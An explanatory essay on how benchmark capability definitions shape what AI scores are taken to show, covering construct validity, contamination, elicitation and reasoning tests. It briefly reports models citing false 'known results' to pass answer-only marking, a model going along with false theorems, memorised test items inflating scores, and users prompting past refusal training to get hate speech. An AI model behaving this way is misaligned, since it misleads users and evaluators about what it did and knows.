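# How benchmark capability definitions determine what a score is taken to show

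## What a benchmark score records and what a capability claim adds

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to compare AI models. Benchmarks for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, cover mathematics, science, programming and common sense, among other things.

People usually take a benchmark score to show more than success on the test. Kearns (2025) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were general capabilities, so that a good score on a mathematics test becomes an ability to reason mathematically. How well the score supports that claim depends on decisions the score does not show, such as how the benchmark's designers defined the ability and which questions they chose.

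An item is one question or task together with the rule for marking its answer. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for US high-school students, has 30 items a year, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer. One year's items make a small benchmark. A suite is several benchmarks published or reported together. MathArena, a project of ETH Zurich and the Sofia institute INSAIT, runs a suite of mathematics benchmarks.

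### One score, three statements

In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested models on that year's mathematics competitions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted each of the 30 problems of the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament four times and got 99 of 120 answers right, a score of 82.5%. A reader might conclude that the model got about four in five of these answers right, that it would do about as well on similar problems, or that it can reason mathematically.

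A benchmark score records how well a model did on particular items under particular conditions, and that record is true if the marking was sound.

A benchmark score records a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions, and a capability claim adds a prediction about new ones. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls the first quantity "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy", and warns that evaluators often fail to make clear which one they mean. The margin of error depends on which is meant. Balunovic and colleagues treat every answer as a separate trial, with variance p(1 − p)/N for a success rate p over N answers. With 120 answers at 82.5%, that gives a 95% margin of about 7 points either way. But those 120 answers are four attempts at each of 30 problems. In the extreme case where a model either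 always solves a problem or always fails it, the repeats add no information about new problems, so N is effectively 30 and the margin doubles to about 14 points. When NIST analysed 22 models on a set of hard science questions, some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Even the wider margin applies only if the new problems come from the same pool as the old ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.5% on the AIME, 90.0% on Brown University's contest and 58.1% on Carnegie Mellon's, all from the same year and with short final answers. Harder problems may explain much of the low Carnegie Mellon score, though OpenAI's GPT-5 scored between 88% and 95% on these three contests and a fourth. The second statement doesn't mean very much until someone specifies which problems count as "similar".

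The third statement claims a capability, something a model can supposedly do beyond the items in the test, and so goes furthest beyond the data. On the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for full proofs, Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 13 of 42 points, even though it submitted the best of 32 attempts at each problem. Models have since become far better at proofs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, but the mismatch between answers and proofs persisted in some models. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 86%, 82% and 78% on competition problems with final answers. On the proofs of the 2026 USA olympiad, they scored 74%, 95% and 47%. The olympiad has only six problems, and the team cautions against ranking models on so few, but the final-answer scores alone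 gave no hint of a gap that large.

On one MathArena question, models gave the right answer without proving it. The problem concerns networks of one-way links in which no point has more than four links, and the task is to find what share of the points must be deleted, in the worst case, to leave no loops. About a tenth of the attempts gave the correct answer, 3/7. These attempts had found the worst-case network, which has seven points, but none correctly proved that no other network is worse, and some cited "known results" that were false. They all counted as correct because the marking rule required only a number.

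### Capabilities, constructs and propensities

Mathematical reasoning is a construct, an attribute that nobody can observe directly and testers infer from results. To test for a construct, they need an operational definition, which states the tasks, conditions and scores that will count as showing it. MathArena's ArXivMath benchmark, for instance, takes questions from new research papers. Its operational definition of research-level reasoning is roughly that the model's final answer matches the paper's, with Python available but no internet access. Dekoninck and colleagues accept that this cannot measure the ability to write a complete proof.

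Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the named construct. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) asks whether benchmarks of paid professional work measure anything distinct from general test-taking. If they do not, the label may be wrong even if the scores are accurate. Theorists of testing disagree about what sort of evidence settles such a question. Some benchmark papers do not make the third statement. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026), for example, presents its scores as observed performance rather than underlying competence.

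Many safety questions concern propensity rather than capability. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally describes a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. A model may be able to spot a false theorem and still tend to go along with it. MathArena's BrokenArXiv benchmark asks models to try to prove false statements. On the March 2026 edition, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 13.8%. When the testers instead let the model disprove a statement and asked whether it was true or false, the model correctly labelled 61% of the false statements and 81% of the true ones. Random guessing would label about half of each correctly, so the model's skill was modest, but greater than the first prompt brought out. Dekoninck and colleagues regard the second version as a test of mathematical capability and the first as a stress test of reliability.

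Ordinary scores also reflect both capability and propensity. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports experiments in which differences in propensities such as risk aversion led to predictable differences in task performance between systems with similar capabilities. A wrong answer can therefore result from a propensity as well as from a lack of skill.

### When failure does not show inability

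Cognitive scientists have long separated competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, its expression on one occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates the difference with one student who cheats and passes without knowing the material, and another who knows it but fails out of anxiety. The paper argues that language model researchers almost always guard against mistaking good performance for competence, but neglect the opposite error of mistaking poor performance for a lack of competence. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example where this neglected error could occur, in which a model without chat training cannot produce the required answer format, but the probabilities it assigns reveal that it has the skill.

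Elicitation is the prompting, tools and training that testers use to get a model's best performance. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* says that doing it well helps testers avoid underestimating what models can do. The effect can be large. MathArena at first let models run code at most 20 times per problem on Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. When the team raised the limit to 200, DeepSeek-v3.2's score rose from 25% to 50%. The original comparison was fair in the sense that every model had the same limit, but it measured the ability to solve the puzzles within 20 runs. In another case, the phrase "think step by step" in the prompt made Gemini 3 Flash stop reasoning too early, and its score rose significantly when the testers deleted it.

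Models sometimes fail a question because the question is flawed, so choosing questions that models fail can also select for flawed ones. The MathArena team found this when it built a set of especially hard problems from ones that leading models had failed. Late in the process, 24 problems remained, and closer checking showed that half had flaws that made them unsolvable for the best models.

*Frontier Lag* (2026) concludes that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". It cites work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which changing the elicitation mattered much more on certain tasks than changing the model version. This strict standard seems right for negative claims in particular. One success, even under odd conditions, shows that success is possible, but a model that failed might have succeeded with a better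 prompt or a longer time limit, and testers cannot try every prompt.

### When success does not show ability

Contamination occurs when benchmark material, or something close to it, gets into a model's training data. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes two levels. In task contamination, the model has trained on many problems of the same type as those in the test. Someone who has seen three school word problems may have to reason through the fourth, while someone who has seen 10,000 can solve the next by following a familiar pattern. In test-data contamination, the training data includes the test items or near copies, so the model may be able to answer from memory.

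Balunovic and colleagues found signs of contamination by comparing models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. They plotted each model's two scores against each other and drew a line through the pairs of scores that would put a human contestant at the same percentile in both years. The line accounts for one exam being harder than the other. The 2024 exam had been online for longer, and many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on it than the line predicted.

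*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) provides more direct evidence. It tested four base models (models that have not yet had chat training) by giving each a few solved examples and a test question, then letting it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers, none of which were in the prompt. It reproduced 80% of the items in GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics. Marking every leaked item wrong lowered its GSM8K score from 91% to 17%. The same adjustment across 20 benchmarks lowered its average from 85 to 69 and moved it from first of the four models to last.

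Neither 91% nor 17% is a good estimate of how well ERNIE does school mathematics. The higher figure gives credit for items the model could recite. The lower one counts all of those items as failures, which is probably too harsh because the model might have solved some without having seen them. However, the check also misses items the model memorised but did not write out word for word. The recitations prove that the model had seen the items, but its ability remains unknown. One remedy is to keep the questions secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reported that NIST began a testing programme in July 2026 on datasets that developers cannot see.

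### From a definition to a decision

Seven steps separate an idea such as "mathematical reasoning" from a decision that relies on it. People make a choice at each step, and MathArena's published methods show most of these choices.

1. Define the capability: someone decides what the word includes. MathArena's suite covers final answers, false claims and formal proofs, and leaves out forming conjectures and explaining ideas.
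2. Choose the items: someone decides which questions will stand for the capability. For ArXivLean, where models write proofs that a computer checks, a reviewer keeps only statements whose proofs are reasonable to formalise. Without that filter models score near zero.
3. Mark them: someone decides what earns credit. On the current BrokenArXiv, calling a false statement false earns three points and admitting an inability to prove it earns two, so a model that always abstained would score 66.7%.
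4. Group tests under names: someone decides which ability each test will represent. MathArena lists BrokenArXiv under "reliability", though the stated reason for building it is that models should be honest about their progress.
5. Combine the scores: someone decides how much each test counts. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol leads the suite with 80.6% overall, a figure that covers 90% or more on final answers and 36% on formal proofs, where Anthropic's Opus 5.5 beats it.
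6. Interpret the result: someone decides which of the three statements to make, about these items, similar items or the capability.
7. Use it in a decision: someone decides what score is good enough to buy, approve or release a system.

The people at the last step seldom made the earlier choices. According to *One Capability or Many?*, public leaderboards have become the main tool for comparing and buying leading models, and a leaderboard shows the product of the fifth step. Regulators depend on benchmarks too. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) lists the places where the EU's AI Act relies on them, including the rules for deciding which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk. Developers' safety reports compare test results with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous skill that call for stronger safeguards.

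Such readers could in principle work back to the first step, but they would often find little there. *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, found that roughly half test abstract qualities such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness" without a clear, uncontested definition. Yet these readers need to know about the capability. Kearns remarks that users and policymakers care whether a system can do mathematics, and not much about how it does on any one mathematics test, because they may want it to file taxes, price insurance or teach children.

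## Why one score fits several capability claims

A capability claim covers cases that nobody has tested, and any set of test results fits more than one claim. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated the general problem with emeralds in 1955. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, applies Goodman's example to AI benchmarks.

### Green, grue and legal reasoning

Goodman invented the word "grue" for anything that is green and examined before some future time t, or blue and not examined before t. Every emerald examined so far is green and therefore also grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first new emerald examined after t will be green if the first claim is true and blue if the second is. Hardly anyone would expect blue, but the observations alone don't explain why.

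Suppose a model does well on a legal benchmark in which each item supplies a passage of law and asks a question about it. Its success could be described as "general legal reasoning", "answering questions about supplied text" or "recognising familiar question patterns", and all three descriptions fit every scored item. But suppose a lawyer then asks the model for a memo that requires finding the current law, comparing sources and citing them. The lawyer would expect a good memo if the model had general legal reasoning, but would have little reason to expect one if it were only skilled with supplied text.

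It is tempting to respond by adding more items. Bayes' rule shows why this fails if the new items follow the same rule as the old ones. Let G be the hypothesis that the model has general legal reasoning, T the hypothesis that it can only answer questions about supplied text, and D the test results. Then

P(G | D) / P(T | D) = [P(D | G) / P(D | T)] × [P(G) / P(T)].

If every item supplies its text, G and T can give the same probability to every possible set of results. The first fraction on the right is then exactly 1, whether there are 100 answers or 10,000, so the odds don't change. Adding items makes the score more precise but doesn't favor either hypothesis. At 80% correct, going from 100 items to 10,000 shrinks the 95% margin of error from about 8 points either way to less than 1.

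A few items from outside the rule can shift the odds between G and T much more. Suppose that the model must now find the law itself, and that G predicts 80% success on these items and T predicts 30%. If the model gets 8 of 10 right, the odds of G over T rise by a factor of about 200.

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) describes a real case of this kind. BERT, an early Google language model, scored highly on tests of whether one statement follows from another. In 2019, McCoy and colleagues showed that three simple shortcuts could largely explain its success. One was to answer "yes" whenever the conclusion shared enough words with the premise. "The judge saw the baker" shares all its words with "The baker saw the judge" but does not follow from it. When the researchers wrote items on which the shortcuts gave wrong answers, BERT's performance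 fell. More items of the original sort would probably have hidden the problem, because the shortcuts worked on them.

Goodman's own solution was to favor "green" because it has a long record of successful predictions and "grue" has none. Reynolds does not treat such a record as sufficient, and it is especially weak support for claims about AI, because the long record of a word like "reasoning" comes from describing people. Someone who is good at one kind of reasoning is often good at others. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, warns that when researchers apply such words to language models, people naturally interpret them in the human way and infer related abilities that nobody tested.

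No test will eliminate every rival description, since anyone can invent another. But testers can look for the ones that would change what a user should expect, and choose items on which those descriptions predict different results.

### Letting the test define the capability

Operationalists avoid the problem by claiming nothing beyond the test. They treat a benchmark's operational definition as the capability's whole meaning, so "legal reasoning" means success on that benchmark. Nobody has to choose between rival interpretations of the score, and anyone can check the claim by running the test again. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) quotes the psychologist Anne Anastasi, who regarded any claim that a test measures more than its criterion, the outcome it predicts, as "pure speculation".

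For some purposes, a claim about the tested behaviour is enough. Cronbach and Meehl accept that when a test is a sample of the work itself, the tested behaviour may be all that matters. For example, a firm that wants a model to sort its invoices can test the model on a random sample of them. The firm needs some statistics to generalise to the rest, but it doesn't need a theory of what sorting ability is.

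The drawback is that the score then gives no information about any other task. Two benchmarks of "legal reasoning" with different items would measure two different capabilities, and success on one would be no reason to expect success on the other until someone had measured how the scores relate. Some psychologists proposed that if a new test predicts the scores on an older one, the evidence gathered for the older test can be applied to the new one. Cronbach and Meehl reply that this is accurate only if the two tests correlate so highly that almost none of the reliable variation in either test's scores is independent of the other. They also point out that a counsellor often has to forecast behaviour in situations where nobody knows the correlation. Someone choosing a language model for a new job faces much the same problem.

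A strict operational definition also leaves no room for a better test of the same thing. Cronbach and Meehl illustrate this with the history of temperature. People first judged heat by touch. The expansion of mercury matched those judgments fairly well, but it gave more regular results, and different observers agreed on the readings. Physicists later explained the connection by the motion of molecules. People now trust the thermometer over the hand, which would make no sense if "hot" meant only "feels hot".

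### Three accounts of a legitimate reading

Anyone who wants to say more than the operationalist needs some other justification. Theorists of psychological testing have proposed three main ones.

Cronbach and Meehl argued that a construct gets its meaning from what they called a nomological network, a system of laws that connect constructs to one another and to things people can observe. The laws may be statistical, and at least some must involve observations. A score supports a claim about the construct when it relates to other measurements as the network predicts.

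Their main example is an imaginary test X that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The correlation needs no interpretation if X is used only to predict sweating. But if a psychologist says X measures proneness to anxiety, someone could object that it measures academic ambition instead. Further results support the anxiety interpretation. X correlates 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by fellow students, 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks disrupt thinking, and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. Its correlations with social class, career aims and values are negligible, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. Each new measurement helps distinguish anxiety from ambition because the two lead to different expectations about the result, whereas repeating the original test could not distinguish them.

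The network also reveals disagreements about definitions. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one person who uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another who includes repressed hostility. The same evidence could convince the second person that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it does not. A test's author therefore has to publish the network so that users can decide whether to accept it.

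A different tradition starts from how people use scores. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick argued that validity is a property of a score's meaning and use, not of the test itself, so the same test might support one conclusion but not another. He named two general threats to validity. A test may leave out important parts of the construct, or its scores may partly reflect something irrelevant, as when difficult wording lowers the science scores of poor readers. The evidence he considered relevant ranges from the content of the items and the processes people use to answer them to the social consequences of using the scores.

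Michael Kane turned this into a method of argument. The tester writes out every inference between the test answers and the proposed use of the score, then looks for evidence for each. Bolder claims need more support. In the 2013 version, as Reynolds summarises it, validation means judging whether the argument is coherent and complete and whether its assumptions are plausible. An argument can still leave out a step. In an analysis from 1992 that Messick discusses, Kane examined seven assumptions behind a test that assigns students to remedial algebra or calculus, but did not ask whether a total score was appropriate. A total score lets strength in one algebra skill make up for weakness in another, though calculus might require both.

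Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. On this account, a correlation between the scores and an attribute is at most a clue that the test measures that attribute. For example, tall people tend to weigh more, but bathroom scales do not measure height. Borsboom and colleagues conclude that validation research should study how the attribute affects the scores, not how it relates to other attributes.

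### What would show that a model has theory of mind?

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend, including when their beliefs are false. In a typical test question, Ana puts her keys in a drawer and leaves the room, Ben moves them to a bag, and the model is asked where Ana will look. A model that answers nine in ten such questions correctly may be keeping track of what each character believes, or it may have learned from many similar stories to name the original hiding place.

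On the network account, testers would first write down what theory of mind should and should not correlate with. Models that do well on the stories should also do well on separately written tests of the same ability, such as detecting sarcasm or noticing a tactless remark, and on practical tasks like explaining what a user has misunderstood. Story scores should correlate much more weakly with memory for unrelated facts. If they correlated just as strongly with factual memory, familiarity with the stories would become a serious rival explanation.

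Kane's method would first require a use. Suppose a company wants the model to tutor children in mathematics by working out what each child wrongly believes. The company's argument might need four steps:

1. The marking correctly identifies good answers about the characters' beliefs.
2. The score carries over to new stories of the same kind.
3. Success with stories carries over to live messages from children, who leave things out and change their minds.
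4. Acting on the model's guesses helps the children learn.

A larger set of stories could support the second step. The third and fourth would need tests with real pupils. If the company claimed only that the model could answer more stories, it would not need those steps.

The causal account requires evidence that something inside the model tracks the characters' beliefs and affects the model's answers. Researchers might find internal activity that appears to represent Ana's belief that the keys are in the drawer. They could then alter it to represent the belief that the keys are in the bag, and see whether the model's answer changes. Since Borsboom and colleagues define validity in terms of differences, researchers would ideally also show that differences between models in this mechanism cause the differences in their scores.

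A model can meet one of these demands and fail another. A model that has learned many social rules of thumb might show all the predicted correlations without tracking beliefs, and so satisfy the network account but not the causal one. Another model might have a real belief-tracking mechanism that works only in short, simple stories. It could meet the causal standard but be useless to the tutoring company.

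### Does a capability claim need a network?

Freiesleben argues that the network account is the best foundation for current research on language models, mainly because of difficulties with the other two. The causal account requires capabilities to exist inside the model, and it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess theory of mind rather than merely behave as if it did. Researchers studying models' internal workings have found mechanisms for narrow things such as particular places, objects and addition, but in Freiesleben's view they have not yet shown a robust link between internal structures and anything as broad as reasoning.

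A defender of the causal account could say that nobody should attribute capabilities to models until that evidence exists. Freiesleben finds this too restrictive, because capability words help people describe and predict what models do whether or not they name something real. The defender could instead say that the capability is the behaviour itself. But a model's behaviour on one test does not cause its behaviour on another, so the defender would have to give up the causal claim and would end up close to the network account.

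The objection to Messick and Kane is that they say a lot about how to justify conclusions but little about what the construct is. A tester could list every inference drawn from the story scores and still not know what "theory of mind" includes. Freiesleben notes that Kane himself accepted that conclusions about theoretical constructs typically need a network.

Freiesleben proposes that researchers design the network before writing any test items. For reasoning, Freiesleben suggests starting with Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used account of human abilities. It places narrow tasks such as continuing sequences and solving syllogisms at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning above them, and general cognitive ability at the top. Researchers would test models on each task, combine the results into a reasoning score, and check whether that score relates to other abilities as the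 theory predicts. For example, the theory predicts that reasoning correlates with working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it.

Some studies suggest that language models score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory. Either the tests are faulty, or the human theory does not fit models, or both. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first, because benchmark design is still immature. That is a reasonable starting point, but if researchers blame the benchmark every time a result conflicts with the human theory, they will never discover that models' abilities have a different structure. Cronbach and Meehl offer some protection against this by requiring fresh data for any revised test or network.

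Borsboom and colleagues object that few psychological terms have a network of relations detailed enough to pick out only one attribute. Freiesleben replies that this was partly a practical limit, because psychologists struggle to give the same people dozens of tests, whereas running another benchmark on the same model is easy. This answers only part of the objection. More benchmarks add relations to the network, but they do not add independent models, and developers tend to improve many abilities at once. Correlations between scores may then reflect general progress rather than a particular link between two abilities. Cronbach and Meehl also accept that several ways of organising a network may be equally defensible for a time, so a good network reduces Goodman's problem but does not remove it.

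Reynolds defends the argument-based approach by limiting its purpose. Evaluators use it to judge whether a result supports a particular conclusion about particular new cases, which they can often do without naming a capability. They do not use it to define "reasoning" or to infer from scores that a model has it. Even a strong network would leave practical questions open. It might show that a model has a reasoning ability without showing that the ability persists when a company builds the model into a search tool, or that lawyers catch the tool's mistakes. Evidence for each of these steps separately would not necessarily support the overall conclusion.

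This does not fully answer Freiesleben, because Reynolds succeeds partly by not making the claim that Freiesleben wants to justify. The tutoring company can drop the words "theory of mind" and claim only that its model spots pupils' misconceptions in algebra. It then needs evidence about pupils and algebra, but it doesn't need a network. A developer who announces that a model has theory of mind invites readers to expect much more, and someone has to state which of those expectations belong to the claim. Freiesleben seems right to demand a network for that purpose.

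### Capability as success when the model tries

Harding and Sharadin instead ask what it is for a model to have a capability, whatever test is used to detect it. They adapt an old idea about human abilities and answer that, roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". They count a model as trying to add, for instance, when aiming at addition is the best explanation of its output, and they do not assume that models have intentions.

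A model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X across a range of questions whenever aiming at X best explains its output. These conditions include the prompt and the method for choosing each word of the output. One suitable set is enough, so a model does not lose a capability when someone prompts it badly. Requiring reliability rules out a program that outputs random words and is occasionally right.

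The condition about trying excludes answers that are correct only by coincidence. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model outputs 57, which happens to be correct. Harding and Sharadin propose checking such cases by changing the question. If the model is adding, its answer should change after a relevant change, such as replacing 23 with 24, and stay the same after an irrelevant one, such as writing "plus" instead of the sign. The model that repeats 57 fails the first check. A model following an instruction to pick a random number between 50 and 60 would probably fail the second.

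Their evaluation method applies this check to many questions under several sets of conditions. The tester discards answers that do not count as attempts and measures the success rate among the rest. A wrong answer can still count as an attempt, so the tester does not discard every failure. But if the model attempts only a narrow range of questions, the remaining answers are weak evidence.

Separating attempts from successes helps explain some effects of training and prompting. Asking a model to reason step by step can make its attempts more successful. Training a model to refuse requests for hate speech mostly makes it attempt the task less often, and users who find the right prompt can still get hate speech. If the training worked so perfectly that no prompt ever produced an attempt, most people would say that the model had lost the ability, even though it might still succeed if it tried.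 Harding and Sharadin acknowledge this problem and suggest requiring that the model have some action practically available to it that would lead to success.

They also allow for abilities that hold only in a particular setting. An imaginary character, Kevin, has memorised which vases in a collection are Ming and which are forgeries. He cannot detect forgeries in general, but an auctioneer who sells only those vases can safely employ him. Similarly, a model that has memorised every question it will meet in a job can do that job, even though its score would mislead anyone who planned to use it elsewhere.

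The check with altered questions is easy to apply to theory of mind. If Ana watches through a window while Ben moves the keys, the answer should change from the drawer to the bag. If Ana is merely renamed Maria, the answer should still be the drawer. A model that always names the original hiding place fails when Ana watches. A model that follows the rule "people know only what they have seen" passes both checks, but fails if Ben phones Ana to tell her about the bag. Each altered story rules out some rival explanations and leaves others. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour alone can never fully settle which explanation is best, and that researchers may have to examine the model's internal workings, which the causal account requires from the start.

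## How a definition becomes questions and marks

Before anyone runs a model, a benchmark's designers decide what the capability includes, which items stand for it and what counts as success.

### What the word includes

People want to know about "mathematical ability" for different reasons. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) contrast a software engineer, who needs to know how accurate a model will be in one application, with a cognitive scientist, who wants to compare models with people. They use Wallach and colleagues' distinction between a background concept, which covers all the ways people use a word, and a systematised concept, the single definition that designers choose for one purpose. Designers need this definition to judge their questions. For example, a word problem that mentions an irrelevant price is a fair item if mathematical ability includes picking out the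 relevant facts, but a flawed one if the term means only calculation.

Bean and colleagues studied how often designers provide such a definition. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, published up to 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini narrowed these to 522. A team of 29 experts then selected the 445 papers that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one, and answered a standard set of questions about each. The team reviewed 46 papers twice, and agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the results depend somewhat on who reviewed each paper.

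Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the benchmarks defined what they measured. Of those definitions, 47.8% were contested, meaning that the term has many possible definitions or no clear one. About 59% of the benchmarks therefore had either no definition or a contested one. A contested definition can still be useful if the designers state it. Bean and colleagues suggest that designers also state what the term excludes, for instance that repeating a memorised answer is not reasoning.

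The reviewers judged that the claims in about 96% of the papers were consistent with the scope of the definition used. However, it is easy to keep claims within the scope of a vague definition.

### Which questions stand for it

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues argued that no finite set of questions can represent a "general" ability. The title comes from a children's book about a museum that claims to contain everything in the world but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

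Raji and colleagues' main examples were two influential benchmarks of the time, GLUE and ImageNet. The designers of GLUE, a suite for "general language understanding", informally surveyed their colleagues and received 30 proposals. They cut these to fewer than ten tasks, largely for practical reasons such as licences, awkward formats and whether models still had room to improve. ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in pictures, took its categories from an English word database. About 45% of its images came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India. Raji and colleagues objected that nobody had derived these tasks from a theory of language or vision. They thought adding more tasks would not help, and recommended benchmarks for specific, practical tasks, along with other methods such as error analysis.

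A finite test can support a broader claim, just as a random sample of a firm's invoices can support a claim about the rest. But nobody can draw a random sample from "language understanding" without first deciding what belongs to it. Raji and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest against tests of undefined abilities. It might not apply to a broad test whose designers specified the range of tasks and sampled from that range.

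Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed used random sampling for at least some items. Another 12.3% relied entirely on convenience sampling (using whatever data is easily available), and 27.0% relied on it partly. Convenience sampling can distort results in ways that are easy to miss. For example, contests that ban calculators, such as the AIME, use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so success on them would not predict success with larger numbers.

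### Three definitions of reasoning

In the review, 18.5% of the benchmarks target reasoning. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 school word problems correctly. In one of the problems, Lena buys 3 boxes of 8 pencils and gives away 5 pencils, and the model has to work out how many she has left.

If reasoning means reaching right answers, the model succeeded on 90 problems, including any that it remembered or guessed.

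If reasoning means still answering correctly when names and numbers change, the 90% score is only an upper limit. The model must also answer correctly when Lena becomes Omar and the 3 boxes become 7. The original answers don't show how many of the 90 questions it would still get right after those changes.

If reasoning means following valid steps, the share of questions a model reasons through correctly could be higher or lower than its score of 90%. A model that sets up 3 × 8 − 5 and then writes 18 gets no marks, even though its method is valid. Another model might get full marks by reaching 19 through two errors that cancel out.

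In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) defined logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a new goal. To test for it, they turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Of 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original problems than they typically did on the new versions. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. In a separate test, adding one clause that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer lowered performance by up to 65%. The team suggested that the models of the time imitated reasoning steps from their training data and could not do genuine logical reasoning.

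*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) reran the main test on 20 of the models. After allowing for the tendency of versions of the same problem to be easy or hard together, it found a statistically significant change in only 8 models. The other 12 may still have been affected, since 100 problems may be too few to detect a small drop.

Długosz and colleagues also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals. When they controlled for this, the drop was no longer statistically significant in four of the eight models. Another test let the models write a program to do the calculation, and there Microsoft's small phi-2 showed no significant drop. Długosz and colleagues do not count arithmetic slips as reasoning errors. Someone who expects a reasoner to get the right answer with any numbers would count them, so part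 of the dispute is about what "reasoning" means. The models all had fewer than 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and are now old, so the results are weak evidence about today's leading systems.

Requiring stable answers also affects which problems a test can include. *VAR-MATH* (2025) converted contest problems into templates, but only 24 of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME were suitable. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) points out that new numbers change a problem's mathematical constraints, so a failure may mean the new version is harder.

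In the AIMO Interpretability Challenge, a 2026 competition, whether a model's success counts as "robust" depends on which changes are made to the problem. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) describes the rule. If a model always solves the original problem, its success is "robust" when no type of rewriting lowers accuracy by more than 10 points, and "spurious" when any type lowers it by at least 25. Six types of rewriting, such as new names or added typos, leave the answer unchanged. The seventh adds a statement that contradicts the problem, so the model should reply that there is no solution.

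In a small olympiad sample, the contradictions decided 43% of the labels, though that estimate rests on only seven problems. Surface changes rarely mattered. In a separate test, a small model, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, attempted contradictory problems 274 times. It never pointed out a contradiction, and 44% of the time it gave the answer to the original problem. Whether this is a failure of reasoning depends on whether reasoning includes checking the premises. If the organisers left out the contradictions, many "spurious" successes would probably be relabelled "robust" without any change in the model.

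If reasoning is defined as a series of valid steps, someone has to read the steps to assess it. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that models do very well when they only have to guess whether a proof is correct, but significantly worse when they have to justify their verdict in detail. The gap is smaller for the best models.

"Valid" also needs a definition. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), judges accepted proofs that would earn at least 5 of 7 points, so a proof could pass with a small, easily fixed miscalculation. A proof that outlined the method but left out long algebraic steps failed. Automatic marking adds errors. The marking system in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) gave more than one point too many in 10.8% of cases and more than one point too few in 12.2%. It sometimes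 treated a fatal gap as a missing detail.

### Multiple choice, partial credit and repeated attempts

A model can gain marks on a multiple-choice test by guessing. If it knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly among four options on the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4, so a score of 70% corresponds to knowing 60% of the answers. The options may also help a model find an answer it could not have produced without them.

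Some models fail a benchmark because of its answer format. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) retrained small models and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects. Models that had not learned to answer in the required format scored near 0%, while a model that picks options at random scores 25%. A model can therefore gain about 25 points without learning anything about the subjects.

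Open answers avoid the guessing problem, but the score then depends on how much the model is allowed to write. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on 100 GSM8K problems. The model scored 42% when it had to answer directly and 90% when it could write out its steps. With steps allowed, typos in the problems lowered its score from 90% to 70%. These three scores support different conclusions about whether GPT-4o can do school mathematics.

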